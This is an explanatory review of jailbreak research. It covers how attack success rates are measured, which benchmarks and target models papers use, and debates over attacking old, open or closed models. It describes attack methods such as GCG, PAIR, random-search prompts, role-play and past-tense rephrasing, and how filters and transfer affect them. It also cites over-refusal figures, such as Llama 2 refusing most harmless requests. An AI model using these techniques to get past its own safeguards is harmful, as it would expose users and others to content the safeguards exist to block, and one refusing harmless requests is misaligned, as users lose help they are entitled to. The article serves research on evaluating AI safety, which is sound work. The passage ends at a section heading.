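# Which Models Jailbreak Papers Attack, and Why It Matters

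## How a jailbreak paper measures success

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of text, some of it about weapons, fraud and malicious software. Before release, developers usually train a model further to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input, or a method of producing inputs, that gets the model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) traces the name to the practice of unlocking an iPhone's operating system to reach extra features.

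Refusal training changes how a model tends to answer but leaves much of its knowledge in place. Developers gather harmful requests, many from red teaming (organised attempts to provoke bad answers), and train the model until it is likely to refuse them. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the model's user. It has separate categories for attacks that corrupt the training data or plant instructions in a web page for the model to read later.

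A jailbreak paper presents a jailbreak method and reports how often it worked, usually as an attack success rate (ASR). A paper's headline rate is the ASR in its abstract or main results table. The literature grew quickly. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 studies released between May 2023 and April 2024.

### The parts of an experiment

An experiment starts from a set of base prompts, which are harmful requests in their plain form. The attack alters each base prompt, or alters the settings under which the model runs. The researchers send the result to one or more victim models, also called targets, and allow a certain number of tries per prompt. A judge then marks each response as a success or a failure. Ran and colleagues found four sorts of judge in use: people, searches for stock refusal phrases, chat models such as GPT-4, and purpose-built text classifiers.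 The rate itself is a simple fraction:

ASR = base prompts with a judged success ÷ all base prompts

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the fraction counts goals met, not attacks that worked. If a team makes ten attempts at one base prompt, that prompt still adds only one to the denominator.

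Suppose a team takes 100 base prompts, applies its new attack and sends the results to a model. The judge finds a success for 62 of the prompts, and the team puts 62% in the abstract. That 62% depends on:

- which 100 requests the team picked, and whether some of them repeat one another
- which model it attacked, down to the dated version
- how many of the 100 requests the model would have answered with no attack at all
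- the standing instructions, randomness setting and answer length under which the model ran
- how many tries each request got before the team counted it as a failure
- who or what judged the answers, and by what standard
- whether the team could see inside the model, and whether any filter stood around it

A model may comply with so many harmful requests without an attack that this accounts for an attack's entire success rate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, put plain requests to dozens of models. Zephyr 7B, a small open model tuned for helpfulness but not trained to avoid harmful answers, complied with 83% of the standard text requests. Llama 2 7B Chat, a model of similar size from Meta, complied with none. An attack that scores 62% on those requests against Zephyr therefore does worse than using no attack.

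When Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of tokens (word fragments) that the attacked model generated, success rates under phrase-matching judges changed by up to 30%. Success rates also vary by chance. If the 100 prompts are a random sample from a larger pool, 62 successes are compatible with a true rate of about 52% to 71% at the 95% confidence level, so a rival attack that scored 55% is not clearly worse.

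*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) groups choices like these under dataset, execution and judge. It argues that all three vary between papers, which makes published success rates hard to compare and soon outdated.

### The standard prompt sets

Benchmarks fix some of the choices in advance. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced AdvBench in July 2023, along with GCG, an automated attack that researchers still compare new attacks against. AdvBench holds 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce and 500 harmful instructions for it to follow. Many of the instructions overlap, and when Mazeika and colleagues later merged the equivalent ones, they counted 58 distinct behaviours. The AdvBench paper mainly attacked Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B, an open chat model built on Meta's Llama, but it also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two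 Claude models, Google's PaLM 2 and several small open models.

HarmBench followed in February 2024 with 510 behaviours, of which 110 include an image. It reported results for 33 models. Of these, 24 were open, including the Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen and Mistral families, and nine were closed (versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude, plus Gemini Pro). HarmBench counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to do what was requested, even if it did so badly, as with buggy malicious code. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to separate a model's willingness from its competence, so their success rate does not measure how much harm the answers could do.

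*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, April 2024) is a smaller set of 100 misuse requests, 45 of them from earlier collections including AdvBench and HarmBench. The first four target models were Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The benchmark pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic to identify models that refuse too much. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna. JailbreakBench limits responses to 150 tokens by default, while HarmBench allows 512.

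Chao and colleagues ran four attacks against their four victims with the same base prompts and the same judge.

| Attack | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular hand-written template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| PAIR (automated) | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| Prompt with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

The hand-written template has the highest success rate on Vicuna, by one percentage point, but it never works on the other three models. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched its models against such a well-known prompt. A paper that tested only Vicuna could have reported a success rate of at least 69% for any of the four attacks.

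### Access, and what stands around the model

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. An attacker with black-box access sends prompts and reads the answers. NIST also recognises gray-box cases in between, and notes that query access varies, since some services return word probabilities along with the text.

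Outsiders can normally do white-box work only on models whose weights are public. They can also develop an attack on an open model and then try it on a closed one, and if it works there, the attack is said to transfer. The GCG figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the table are transfer results, because Chao and colleagues optimized the attack on Vicuna and then reused it on those models.

A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a whole category of forbidden requests on one system. An early, narrower example comes from the AdvBench paper, where one string, fitted to 25 requests, succeeded on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. How much any such result should worry a developer depends on the threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, effort and number of tries they have.

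Most jailbreak experiments attack a bare model, whose only protection is its own refusal training. A company's product is often a guarded system, in which filters may check inputs and outputs, staff or software may monitor conversations, and the company may close the accounts of people who misuse it. When Chao and colleagues put one checking layer in front of GPT-4, PAIR's success rate fell from 34% to 1%, and the random-search attack's fell from 78% to 10%. They reused prompts that had worked on the unprotected model without adapting them to the new layer, so the 1% and 10% figures are lower bounds on what a determined attacker could reach.

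Researchers can't always tell from outside whether they have tested a model alone or a model with filters. Mazeika and colleagues believed that OpenAI's programming interface (API) had no filters. They said that Anthropic's and Google's APIs had filters nobody could switch off, which made it impossible to directly measure the robustness of Claude and Gemini themselves. Seven months earlier, the AdvBench paper had said that Anthropic's filter was on the chat website and not in the API. Anthropic may have changed its service in between, or one team may have misunderstood it.

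### Old, withdrawn, small or unprotected

Complaints about weak or outdated victims run together four properties, and a model can have any one of them without the rest.

A model is superseded if its developer had released a successor by the time the paper appeared. It may still be large, well protected and in daily use. *Anthropic models*, an undated third-party list, marks Claude Opus 5 as legacy and Opus 5.5 as active. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a "legacy" model gets no more updates, but requests to it still work. A result on a superseded model may not carry over to its successor, but anyone with access to both can check.

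Once a provider stops serving a retired model, nobody can rerun the test. Claude Opus 4 left Anthropic's API on June 15, 2026, according to Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*. Even if a team attacked it in its first weeks, when it was a new, top-tier model with whatever safeguards Anthropic had put around it, the result is now as hard to verify as one on a forgotten chatbot. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, which lists "limitations on research" among the downsides of retiring models. Benchmark designers plan around it. Mazeika and colleagues left out the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's models because the company had not promised to keep them available past June 2024. Open-weight models don't have this problem, since anyone with a copy of Llama 2, for example, can keep running it.

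Small or low-tier models are a developer's cheaper models, and they can be brand new. For example, the same third-party list shows Claude Haiku 5.5 as active. They also aren't always retired first. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, while Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* scheduled the shutdown of Claude 3 Haiku, the fast, inexpensive model in the same family, for August 23. Retirement dates also differ between platforms, and DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* listed February 25 for Opus 3.

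Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness to jailbreaks within model families. The GCG attack succeeded on 32.5% of behaviours with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and 37.5% with the 70-billion-parameter version. With both sizes of Vicuna, it succeeded about two-thirds of the time. The developer's training mattered far more than size. All of these were open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, so the finding is weak evidence that a cheap commercial model today can stand in for its developer's flagship.

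An unguarded victim is a model with no filters or monitoring around it. If Mazeika and colleagues were right about OpenAI's interface, GPT-4 was unguarded when they tested it, even though it belonged to the company's most capable line and customers used it every day. An unguarded model may still have been trained to refuse harmful requests. However, the HarmBench victims included Mistral 7B and SOLAR 10.7B, whose developers had taken no specific safety measures, so a high success rate on those two hardly counts as breaking a defence.

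Llama 2 7B Chat, run on a researcher's own machine in 2026, is small, superseded and unguarded, and it is the easiest of these models to retest. Fang and colleagues ran 30 published attacks on ten models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-5.1.

### Three views of the literature

*Do not write that jailbreak paper* argues that too many papers repeat known weaknesses in pursuit of slightly higher success rates. The design of JailbreakBench reflects a different view, that older and open models are scientifically sound targets because they don't change while researchers compare attacks on them. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize the success rate itself, which they consider a poor measurement in many published comparisons, whichever model is attacked.

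## The case against more attack papers on known weaknesses

Javier Rando, who studies the security of machine learning, wrote *Do not write that jailbreak paper* in April 2025. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, listed it as a poster that year and published it on its ICLR Blogposts site. Rando regards refusal as a security feature and jailbreaks as a tool for evaluating it, and he does not object to attacks as such. He considers the first jailbreaks worth publishing because they taught researchers that manipulating the input can overcome refusal. He also considers GCG, and the methods that use one language model to attack another, worth publishing because they were new ways of exploiting models at scale.

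He thinks most later papers add little. He compares them to entries in the ImageNet competition, where research teams competed to label the same set of photographs most accurately. In the typical paper, as he describes it, researchers slightly alter a method that they know works on certain models and report a 5% gain on the same models. With 100 base prompts, a gain that small could easily be chance.

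Rando asks authors to decide before they start whether they expect to find a new vulnerability or just a better attack on an old one. He calls a better attack on an old vulnerability "not very interesting academically", and points out that researchers who test robustness still use the original GCG, not its slightly improved successors. *Claudini* (2026) puts the number of GCG's descendants at more than 30. The continued use of GCG is weak evidence that they are useless, though, because researchers may use it to keep their results comparable with earlier ones.

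Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, tested more directly whether a high success rate makes an attack valuable to defenders. They ranked ten kinds of attack by how often each succeeded against Llama 3 8B with no added defence. Then they built a separate defence from examples of each attack and measured how much safer it made the model. The two rankings barely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.215 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). The attack with the highest success rate ranked seventh in usefulness, while role-play, which never succeeded against the undefended model, ranked second.

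This result weakly supports Rando's complaint about chasing scores. The comparison ranks only ten attacks, so a correlation of 0.215 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. It also covers only one small model and one type of defence. The result complicates his choice of example too, because new role-play scenarios are the variation he complains about most.

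### The buffer-overflow comparison

Rando's model of a healthier field is software security, and his example is its research on buffer overflows. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into an area of memory than the area can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. Attackers can use this to take control of the program. The 1996 article "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit" made the technique famous. According to Rando, the academic work that mattered after it either found fundamentally new ways to exploit such errors or defended against them, and academics did not publish hundreds of papers that each presented one more buffer overflow.

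*Memory Errors*, a history up to 2012 by van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues, largely supports him. In 1997 the programmer Alexander Peslyak released a defence that stopped a computer from running code an attacker had placed in the stack, a part of memory. A few months later he described an attack, return-into-libc, that got past it by using code already on the machine. In 2001 another team began to randomize where programs sit in memory, and an attack on that defence appeared the same December.

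Each of these attacks exposed a false assumption behind a particular defence. Peslyak's defence, for example, assumed that attackers had to supply their own code. Putting a harmful request in a new fictional scenario exposes no comparable assumption, and that difference is probably the best way to understand the line Rando draws. Reviewers would still disagree about where that line falls. Rando tells jailbreak authors that small changes to patched attacks contribute very little, but return-into-libc was a reworking of an attack that someone had just blocked.

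Routine exploits also had other outlets. After a self-spreading program brought down much of the internet in 1988, a coordination centre called CERT/CC began collecting vulnerability reports and passing them to vendors. The Bugtraq mailing list, started in 1993, let people discuss vulnerabilities in public without waiting for vendors to act. Defenders could therefore learn of a minor variation even if no academic conference accepted it. Rando's advice would harm defenders more if nobody collected the jailbreak variants that conferences rejected.

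A bigger difference is that memory errors have a lasting fix, because languages such as Rust rule out most of them. As Android's developers wrote more of their new code in such languages, memory errors fell from 76% of the system's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and their number fell too, according to Google (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025.

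Language models have no equivalent of the fixes that other software has for buffer overflows. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) calls jailbreak patches "bandaids" that stop one attack mechanism and may leave many similar ones open. Its example is a simple phrase that overrode developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains part of the difficulty in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Fixes for buffer overflows, he writes, enforce a separation between data and instructions, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

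David C is writing about prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads. Jailbreaks are even harder to defend against in one respect, because the attacker is the user, who is entitled to give instructions. Even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would not determine which of the user's instructions the model should refuse.

The lack of reliable patches strengthens part of Rando's argument, because if everyone knows that a patch leaves the underlying weakness in place, another variation that gets past it is no surprise. But it weakens the comparison with software. Once a vendor fixes an overflow properly, nobody needs to test it again, whereas a known jailbreak may fail on one model and work on the next. Defenders therefore have good reason to keep rerunning old attacks on new models. Such testing is consistent with Rando's view of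 jailbreaks as evaluation tools, and it does not require a new attack or a paper about one.

Williams-King and colleagues instead compare the search for jailbreaks to the search for zero-day exploits, which are attacks that the defender has never seen. On that view, a company would want to hear about any unfamiliar attack that works on its current product, however derivative. That is a reason to report the attack to the company, but it doesn't make the attack a contribution to research.

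### Three tests for a paper worth accepting

*Do not write that jailbreak paper* lists what a jailbreak paper at a main conference should do:

- It should uncover a vulnerability in a model or defence that someone claims is robust.
- It should not iterate on a known vulnerability. Rando's examples are another fictional scenario and another way of encoding a request.
- It should explore new threat models in new commercial models or new kinds of input. He mentions models that handle several kinds of input and agents, which carry out tasks for a user.

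Rando names Circuit Breakers, a 2024 defence that acts on a model's internal representations, as an example of a worthwhile target for the first test. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) had by then challenged the defence's robustness claims in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*.

The first test concerns which model a paper attacks, so a paper can fail it before the attack is even designed. Rando's reason for the test is that findings on other targets probably do not transfer. A high success rate on a model without safety training, such as Mistral 7B, does not refute anyone's claim that the model is safe. The test also requires base prompts to ask for something the model's policy prohibits, because a model that answers a permitted question has not failed.

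The rule doesn't depend on a model's age or size. A small open model with a new defence would qualify, but a new flagship without safety training would not. In practice, older models are less likely to qualify because other researchers have usually broken them already. For example, a 2026 paper that raised the best JailbreakBench result on Llama 2 7B Chat from 90% to 95% would not disprove any claim that people still make.

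How many papers the rule excludes depends on how a reviewer reads it. Rando first asks for a defence or model "claimed to be robust", then for systems "that we know have been trained not to be jailbreakable". Llama 2 7B Chat doesn't fit the first description today but arguably fits the second, since Meta trained it to refuse. A reviewer who applied the first description would reject most new attacks on it, while one who applied the second would reject only attacks on models without refusal training.

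Software security also gives a practical reason to keep some interest in old targets. Van der Veen and colleagues found that criminals' exploit kits updated as late as 2012 still included attacks on flaws from 2006, because many users and administrators had not installed the patches. People can likewise keep using an old open model after researchers lose interest in it.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

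Rando extended the criticism from individual papers to the whole field in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a 2026 ICML paper with Zhang and colleagues. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them. The paper contrasts current work on language models with earlier work on image classifiers. An attacker in that earlier work might be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and the attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Even this well-defined problem remains largely unsolved after a decade.

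They argue that jailbreaks are worse in three ways. First, the problem is harder to define. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and an attacker may type anything. Asking a model to repeat a harmful passage can produce harmful output without revealing any new weakness, and the field has no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

Jailbreaks are also harder to solve than adversarial attacks on image models. With images, researchers could use gradients to search efficiently for the worst input. Text is discrete, which makes that search harder, and the best attacks often come from human experts. Without a reliable way to find the worst case, a defender can't tell whether a defence withstands it. Existing defences are mostly ad hoc, and follow-up work has found that some are less robust than their original evaluations suggested.

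Evaluation is the third problem. Many automated judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly and still let through any harmful answers the judge misses.

The attacked models add to the difficulty. Companies update many influential models without announcing it, so researchers may not know which version they tested, let alone whether filters surrounded it. If an attack works in March and fails in June, an outsider cannot tell whether the company retrained the model, added a filter or blocked that particular prompt. Researchers also cannot compare two defences fairly if the underlying system changes between tests. Two of the four authors, including Rando, work at Anthropic, which sells such closed models.

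This argument is hard to reconcile with the acceptance tests, because the models with the strongest claims to robustness, and the "new production models" of the third test, are often closed systems on which nobody can reliably reproduce results. Rando and colleagues reduce the conflict by separating two valid reasons for attack research and asking researchers to state which one their paper serves. A paper about real-world security can show that a live product causes clear and immediate harm, even if researchers cannot measure that harm precisely. A paper meant to advance scientific understanding should study a narrow, formally defined problem, and a model that stays the same is a better target for that work.

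The paper's argument does not fully support its title. Most of its evidence shows that progress is hard to measure, but progress may still be taking place. The paper also accepts that newer models may generally be harder to attack. It quotes the objection that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy versions to real ones. It agrees that the pixel limit was always a simplified stand-in, but argues that a field unable to solve carefully limited problems has little hope of solving open-ended ones.

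### Objections that Rando records

The ICLR Blogposts version of Rando's post includes three objections from colleagues. One is that authors judge their own impact poorly and tend to believe that theirs is the paper worth writing, so reviewers should help judge it. Rando agrees, and recommends talking to outside colleagues while a project is still an idea. That may help, but outsiders would face the same uncertainty. When GCG appeared in 2023, people already knew that carefully chosen prompts could defeat refusal training. Rando counts it as a new approach partly because its attacks transferred between models, which he calls surprising. A reviewer who saw only the proposal might have called it a better attack on a known weakness.

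Colleagues also told Rando that incremental work draws people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to breakthroughs. He largely agrees, but would prefer those people to work on problems where their effort makes more difference. *Claudini* offers evidence for both sides. AI agents, working largely on their own, produced attack algorithms that beat all the existing ones in the comparison, mostly by recombining and tuning published methods. If software can do this, a human-written paper that does the same is worth less than it used to be. But the agents did much worse without the library of earlier methods, so those small improvements were useful together.

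The last objection is that systems are getting more robust. Rando agrees that they are in practice, but he attributes most of the gain to closed products with many components, which protect users but make independent evaluation harder. He writes that worst-case robustness is still unsolved and that people have broken every system in some way.

Researchers on memory errors had a similar argument. In 2011, during discussions at two leading security conferences, one expert called the problem mostly solved because dozens of commercial products addressed it. Another doubted that research was useful because it clearly could not solve the problem. van der Veen and colleagues, who report these remarks, found that exploits were still increasing and that memory errors accounted for 63% of the exploits in eight criminal exploit kits. In 2013, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues concluded in *SoK: Eternal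 War in Memory* that attackers could defeat every protection then in use. Android's large drop in memory errors came years later, after its developers changed the languages they used for new code.

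## The case for attacking older and open models

Rando wants attack papers to target models and defences that someone claims are robust. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) share his worries about measurement and cite Rando and colleagues as independent support for their diagnosis of the field, but they reach a different conclusion about which models to attack. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, they argue that academics can achieve most by "prioritizing the generation of reliable insights" rather than setting records against the newest commercial systems. They encourage work on open models, including small ones of about 7 billion parameters, because the problem of making even those robust is still unsolved.

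Most of the scientific reasons for attacking older and open models apply to open models of any age. The only scientific reason to prefer old models in particular is to compare a new attack with earlier ones.

### Weights that stay the same

Anyone who keeps a copy of an open model can rerun an experiment on it years later, but a result on a commercial model can be checked only for as long as the provider allows. Chao and colleagues had this problem with JailbreakBench. After they released the prompts that GCG had produced, the attack's success rate on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%. It had been 47% on GPT-3.5, and they suspect that safety patches caused the drop. The benchmark specifies a dated version of GPT-3.5, so even a precise version label may not guarantee the same behaviour. The team also wanted a judge that would not change, so they chose the open Llama 3 70B over GPT-4 after finding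 that the two agreed with human annotators about equally often.

Providers also retire commercial models. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) measured how soon this happens to models used in published medical research. They searched the abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers that applied a named language model, and analyzed the 50 most-used models across 5,242 papers. Some papers used several models, so the analysis has 8,931 pairings of a paper with a model. In 41.6% of the pairings, the model's retirement date fell before publication or within two years after it. In 256 pairings, the provider had retired the model before the paper came out.

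The 41.6% figure understates the problem for commercial models because the total includes open models, which have no retirement date, and consumer products whose versions nobody can track. Without them, the share is about 54%.

Retirement dates apply to everyone, including jailbreak researchers. Wolfrath and colleagues list October 23, 2026 as the scheduled retirement date for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the two closed models among JailbreakBench's first four target models. The other two, Vicuna and Llama 2, have no such date. The percentages don't apply to security research, since they depend on which models medical researchers choose and how long medical journals take to publish.

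Retiring a model harms security research differently from medical research. A medical team can often try the same method on the successor, but a jailbreak result is a finding about the model itself. However, once a provider stops serving a model, nobody can misuse it through that provider.

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) measured how long scientists keep using a model. It covers 62 models and about 108,000 papers that cite them, about 22,500 of which used a model in their methods. Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stays at or above half its peak. Lifespan fell by 23% with each later release year. At that rate, a model released in 2023 would have about a third of the lifespan of one released in 2019.

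This result concerns adoption and provides little evidence about whether anyone can rerun an old experiment. Of the 55 models in Trišović's breakdown of how fast models reach their peak, 53 are open, so their weights remain available after most scientists have stopped using them. The sample also contains no model released after 2023. The result still gives reason for caution about common reference models, because an open model can stay available indefinitely but lose its value for comparison once other teams stop testing it.

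Fixed weights don't guarantee a fixed result either. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, in several setups that a careful researcher might use. The setups differed in settings such as the chat format, which marks where each speaker's turn begins, and the system message, which holds the model's standing instructions.

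| Setup | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat format from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Meta's recommended chat format | 77% |
| Meta's format, with the weights stored at lower precision | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

Two papers could therefore attack identical weights with the same method and report rates 38 points apart. An open model lets a third team find out why by changing one setting at a time, but only if the papers recorded their settings. When Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks under the original papers' conditions, they found that some papers had omitted such details, and they treat the remaining differences as estimates.

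### Gradients and activations

Some experiments require access to a model's internals. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), white-box access lets auditors run stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly, and train it further.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues explain why stronger attacks matter with a pair of bounds. A defender wants to know the largest change in a model's output that any permitted input could cause. Nobody can usually compute it, but it lies between two quantities that researchers can sometimes obtain:

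change found by an attack ≤ largest possible change ≤ limit set by a mathematical proof

Proofs of this kind are hard to obtain for image classifiers and harder still for language models, so defenders depend on the left-hand side. A weak attack leaves a wide gap between what researchers found and what is possible. For image classifiers, gradient-based attacks narrowed that gap most reliably, and researchers came to expect authors to test defences with them. Testing with gradients also follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works.

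Internal access also lets researchers study why an attack works, including the open question of why some jailbreaks transfer between models and others don't. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity* (2025) reports that transfer was more likely when the two models had similar internal representations of inputs and when the jailbreak was strong on the first model. The researchers then made one model more like another by training it on the other's answers to harmless requests, and transfer improved. This experiment is better evidence that similarity causes transfer than the correlation alone, and it required access to the internal representations and to the weights of the model being trained.

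Using gradients does not guarantee a strong test of a language model, however. In the JailbreakBench comparison, GCG, which uses gradients, almost never worked on Llama 2 7B Chat, while the random-search attack usually worked and needed only the model's next-word probabilities. A team that relied on GCG would have concluded that the model was very robust. White-box experiments can support claims about how a particular model fails, but a low attack success rate in such an experiment is weak evidence that the model is safe.

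Researchers can compute gradients on a recent open model too, and its safety training is probably closer to current practice, so the need for gradients isn't a reason to choose an older model either.

### A common reference model

If one team reports a 60% success rate on an old model and another reports 50% on a newer one, it's unclear which attack is stronger. Testing both attacks on the same model removes one source of confusion. Chao and colleagues therefore suggest that anyone submitting an attack to JailbreakBench include results on Vicuna and Llama 2 "for direct comparison with previous attacks", although they accept results on any model. Mazeika and colleagues applied the same idea on a larger scale in HarmBench, comparing 18 attack methods on a common set of models and defences. Schwinn and colleagues want reviewers to value such comparability above record success rates.

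The comparison holds only for the model researchers tested, as the hand-written template's failure outside Vicuna showed. Testing on a familiar model also becomes less informative as attacks improve. Once one attack succeeds on 90% of requests to Llama 2, a better one can raise the success rate by at most ten percentage points.

Years of testing on the same few benchmarks can also favour methods that overfit to them. Beyer and colleagues give an example from defence research. The HarmBench team trained a model called R2D2 to resist GCG, an attack designed to make a model begin its answer with a set phrase. R2D2 also held up relatively well against other attacks with that aim but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on the phrase. Researchers who keep tuning their attacks on Llama 2 run a similar risk of overfitting.

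An old model is therefore most useful as a control, tested alongside a newer one. The need for comparison is a reason to include Llama 2 in a results table, but not to test only Llama 2.

### One counterexample is enough

A claim that a defence is robust covers every input an attacker may use, so a single genuine success refutes it. The age of the underlying model doesn't matter, because the claim is about that model with that defence. Earlier research on adversarial inputs relied heavily on this kind of refutation. According to Schwinn and colleagues, researchers broke more than 50 defences published at leading machine-learning venues, using attacks tailored to them. Many of those defences protected simple classifiers, but breaking them still taught the field which ideas did not work.

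The argument applies only when the attack has a claim to refute, which is the point of Rando's first acceptance test. There is such a claim when the attack targets a new defence built on Llama 2, but no longer when it targets Llama 2 alone.

A person should also read the answer to check that the success is real before anyone announces that an attack has broken a defence. Beyer and colleagues warn that attacks with many tries benefit from a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, an attack that fails on all 100 tries still has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success.

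Even a genuine counterexample shows only that failure is possible. Rando and colleagues distinguish average-case from worst-case robustness, and think developers may have improved the first while barely improving the second. A single successful attack is evidence about the worst case, but it does not show how often ordinary attackers succeed or whether their task is getting harder.

### Open models in use

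Open models also matter as products. They account for 12.2% of the pairings in Wolfrath and colleagues' sample, with 193 papers using DeepSeek-R1 and 133 using Llama 2. These figures cover published research, so they don't show how many hospitals or companies run such models. But anyone who runs Llama 2 has a direct interest in attacks on it, and Meta cannot remotely patch a copy on someone else's machine.

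The danger a jailbreak adds depends on what the attacker can do. Rando and colleagues point out that people who have downloaded a model can train it further until it stops refusing. These people have little need for a clever prompt. A jailbreak matters more when the attacker can only send messages, for example to a customer-service assistant that a company has built on an open model. The company may have added its own filters, which a test of the bare model will miss.

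Some developers try to build safeguards that survive further training. Qi and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that these safeguards are very hard to evaluate and that evaluations can easily make them look more durable than they are. They advise researchers to "carefully cabin claims" to narrow, well-defined threat models. Attack papers should follow the same advice and state whether the assumed attacker has the model's weights or can only use a chat window.

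### How far the results reach

A careful experiment on an old open model can support a claim about that model, about how attack methods compare on it, or about a mechanism inside it, but not, without further evidence, a claim that "LLMs" share the weakness. Results often fail to carry over even from one open model to another. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested whether strings optimized to jailbreak one model would work on others. They observed "poor and inconsistent transfer" across 13 open models.

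Evidence on whether open models can stand in for closed ones is mixed. Schwinn and colleagues expect open models to become more representative as they improve. *OpenRT* (2026) partly supports this view. It compared 20 models that handle images as well as text, and found that open and proprietary models were about equally susceptible to the attacks overall. But the only two models with an average attack success rate below 30%, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were closed, so a study limited to open models would have missed the two hardest targets.

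The gap is much larger for image generators. In *CIPHER* (2026), the best of ten attacks succeeded about 95% of the time on three open Stable Diffusion models, while none reached 3.5% on OpenAI's GPT-image-2. Image generators are not chat models, and filters around the commercial product may explain part of the difference. Still, the result shows that a success rate from an open model can badly mislead someone who wants to know about a product. Age may widen the gap, since *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that the models older attacks first targeted may have been more susceptible than newer ones.

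Schwinn and colleagues raise similar objections to their own position. Real attackers have to get past filters and monitoring as well as the model, and success in a simplified setting can create a false sense of security. People also find some weaknesses only by experimenting with realistic requests. For example, they discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense jailbroke most leading models, which automated attacks had not revealed. Schwinn and colleagues also concede that open models may always lag behind proprietary ones, in which case academics could spend their time rediscovering mistakes that companies already know about.

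## The case that success rates cannot be compared

Testing two attacks on the same frozen model removes one difference between the tests. But Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that even if two teams also use the same base prompts and judge, their success rates may not show which attack is stronger. The paper doesn't recommend any particular kind of target model, because the problem arises with both old and new ones.

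Chouldechova and colleagues start with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is also assuming that the results apply to other patients and that three-year survival is a sensible measure of benefit. Competent researchers would not compare two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak papers make equivalent comparisons between attack success rates.

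### What a success rate estimates

A jailbreak experiment also uses a sample to learn about something larger. To state exactly what, Chouldechova and colleagues define a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

- a success criterion, which settles whether a given response to a given request is behaviour the developer wants to prevent
- a distribution of goals, meaning the range of harmful requests that matter and how likely each one is
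- conditions, such as the attacker's access, resources and information

Together these define a true success probability, *a*, the chance that an attack made under those conditions meets the criterion for a request drawn from that distribution. Nobody can observe *a* directly, so an experiment substitutes a list of base prompts for the distribution and a judge for the criterion. The resulting ASR is an estimate of *a*.

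A comparison of two ASRs has to meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR is a good estimate of its own probability. A definition can be precise and still describe the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus", which researchers could measure perfectly without learning anything about safety.

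Using more base prompts would reduce random error, but it would not reduce any bias from how a team counts or judges successes.

### One try against 392

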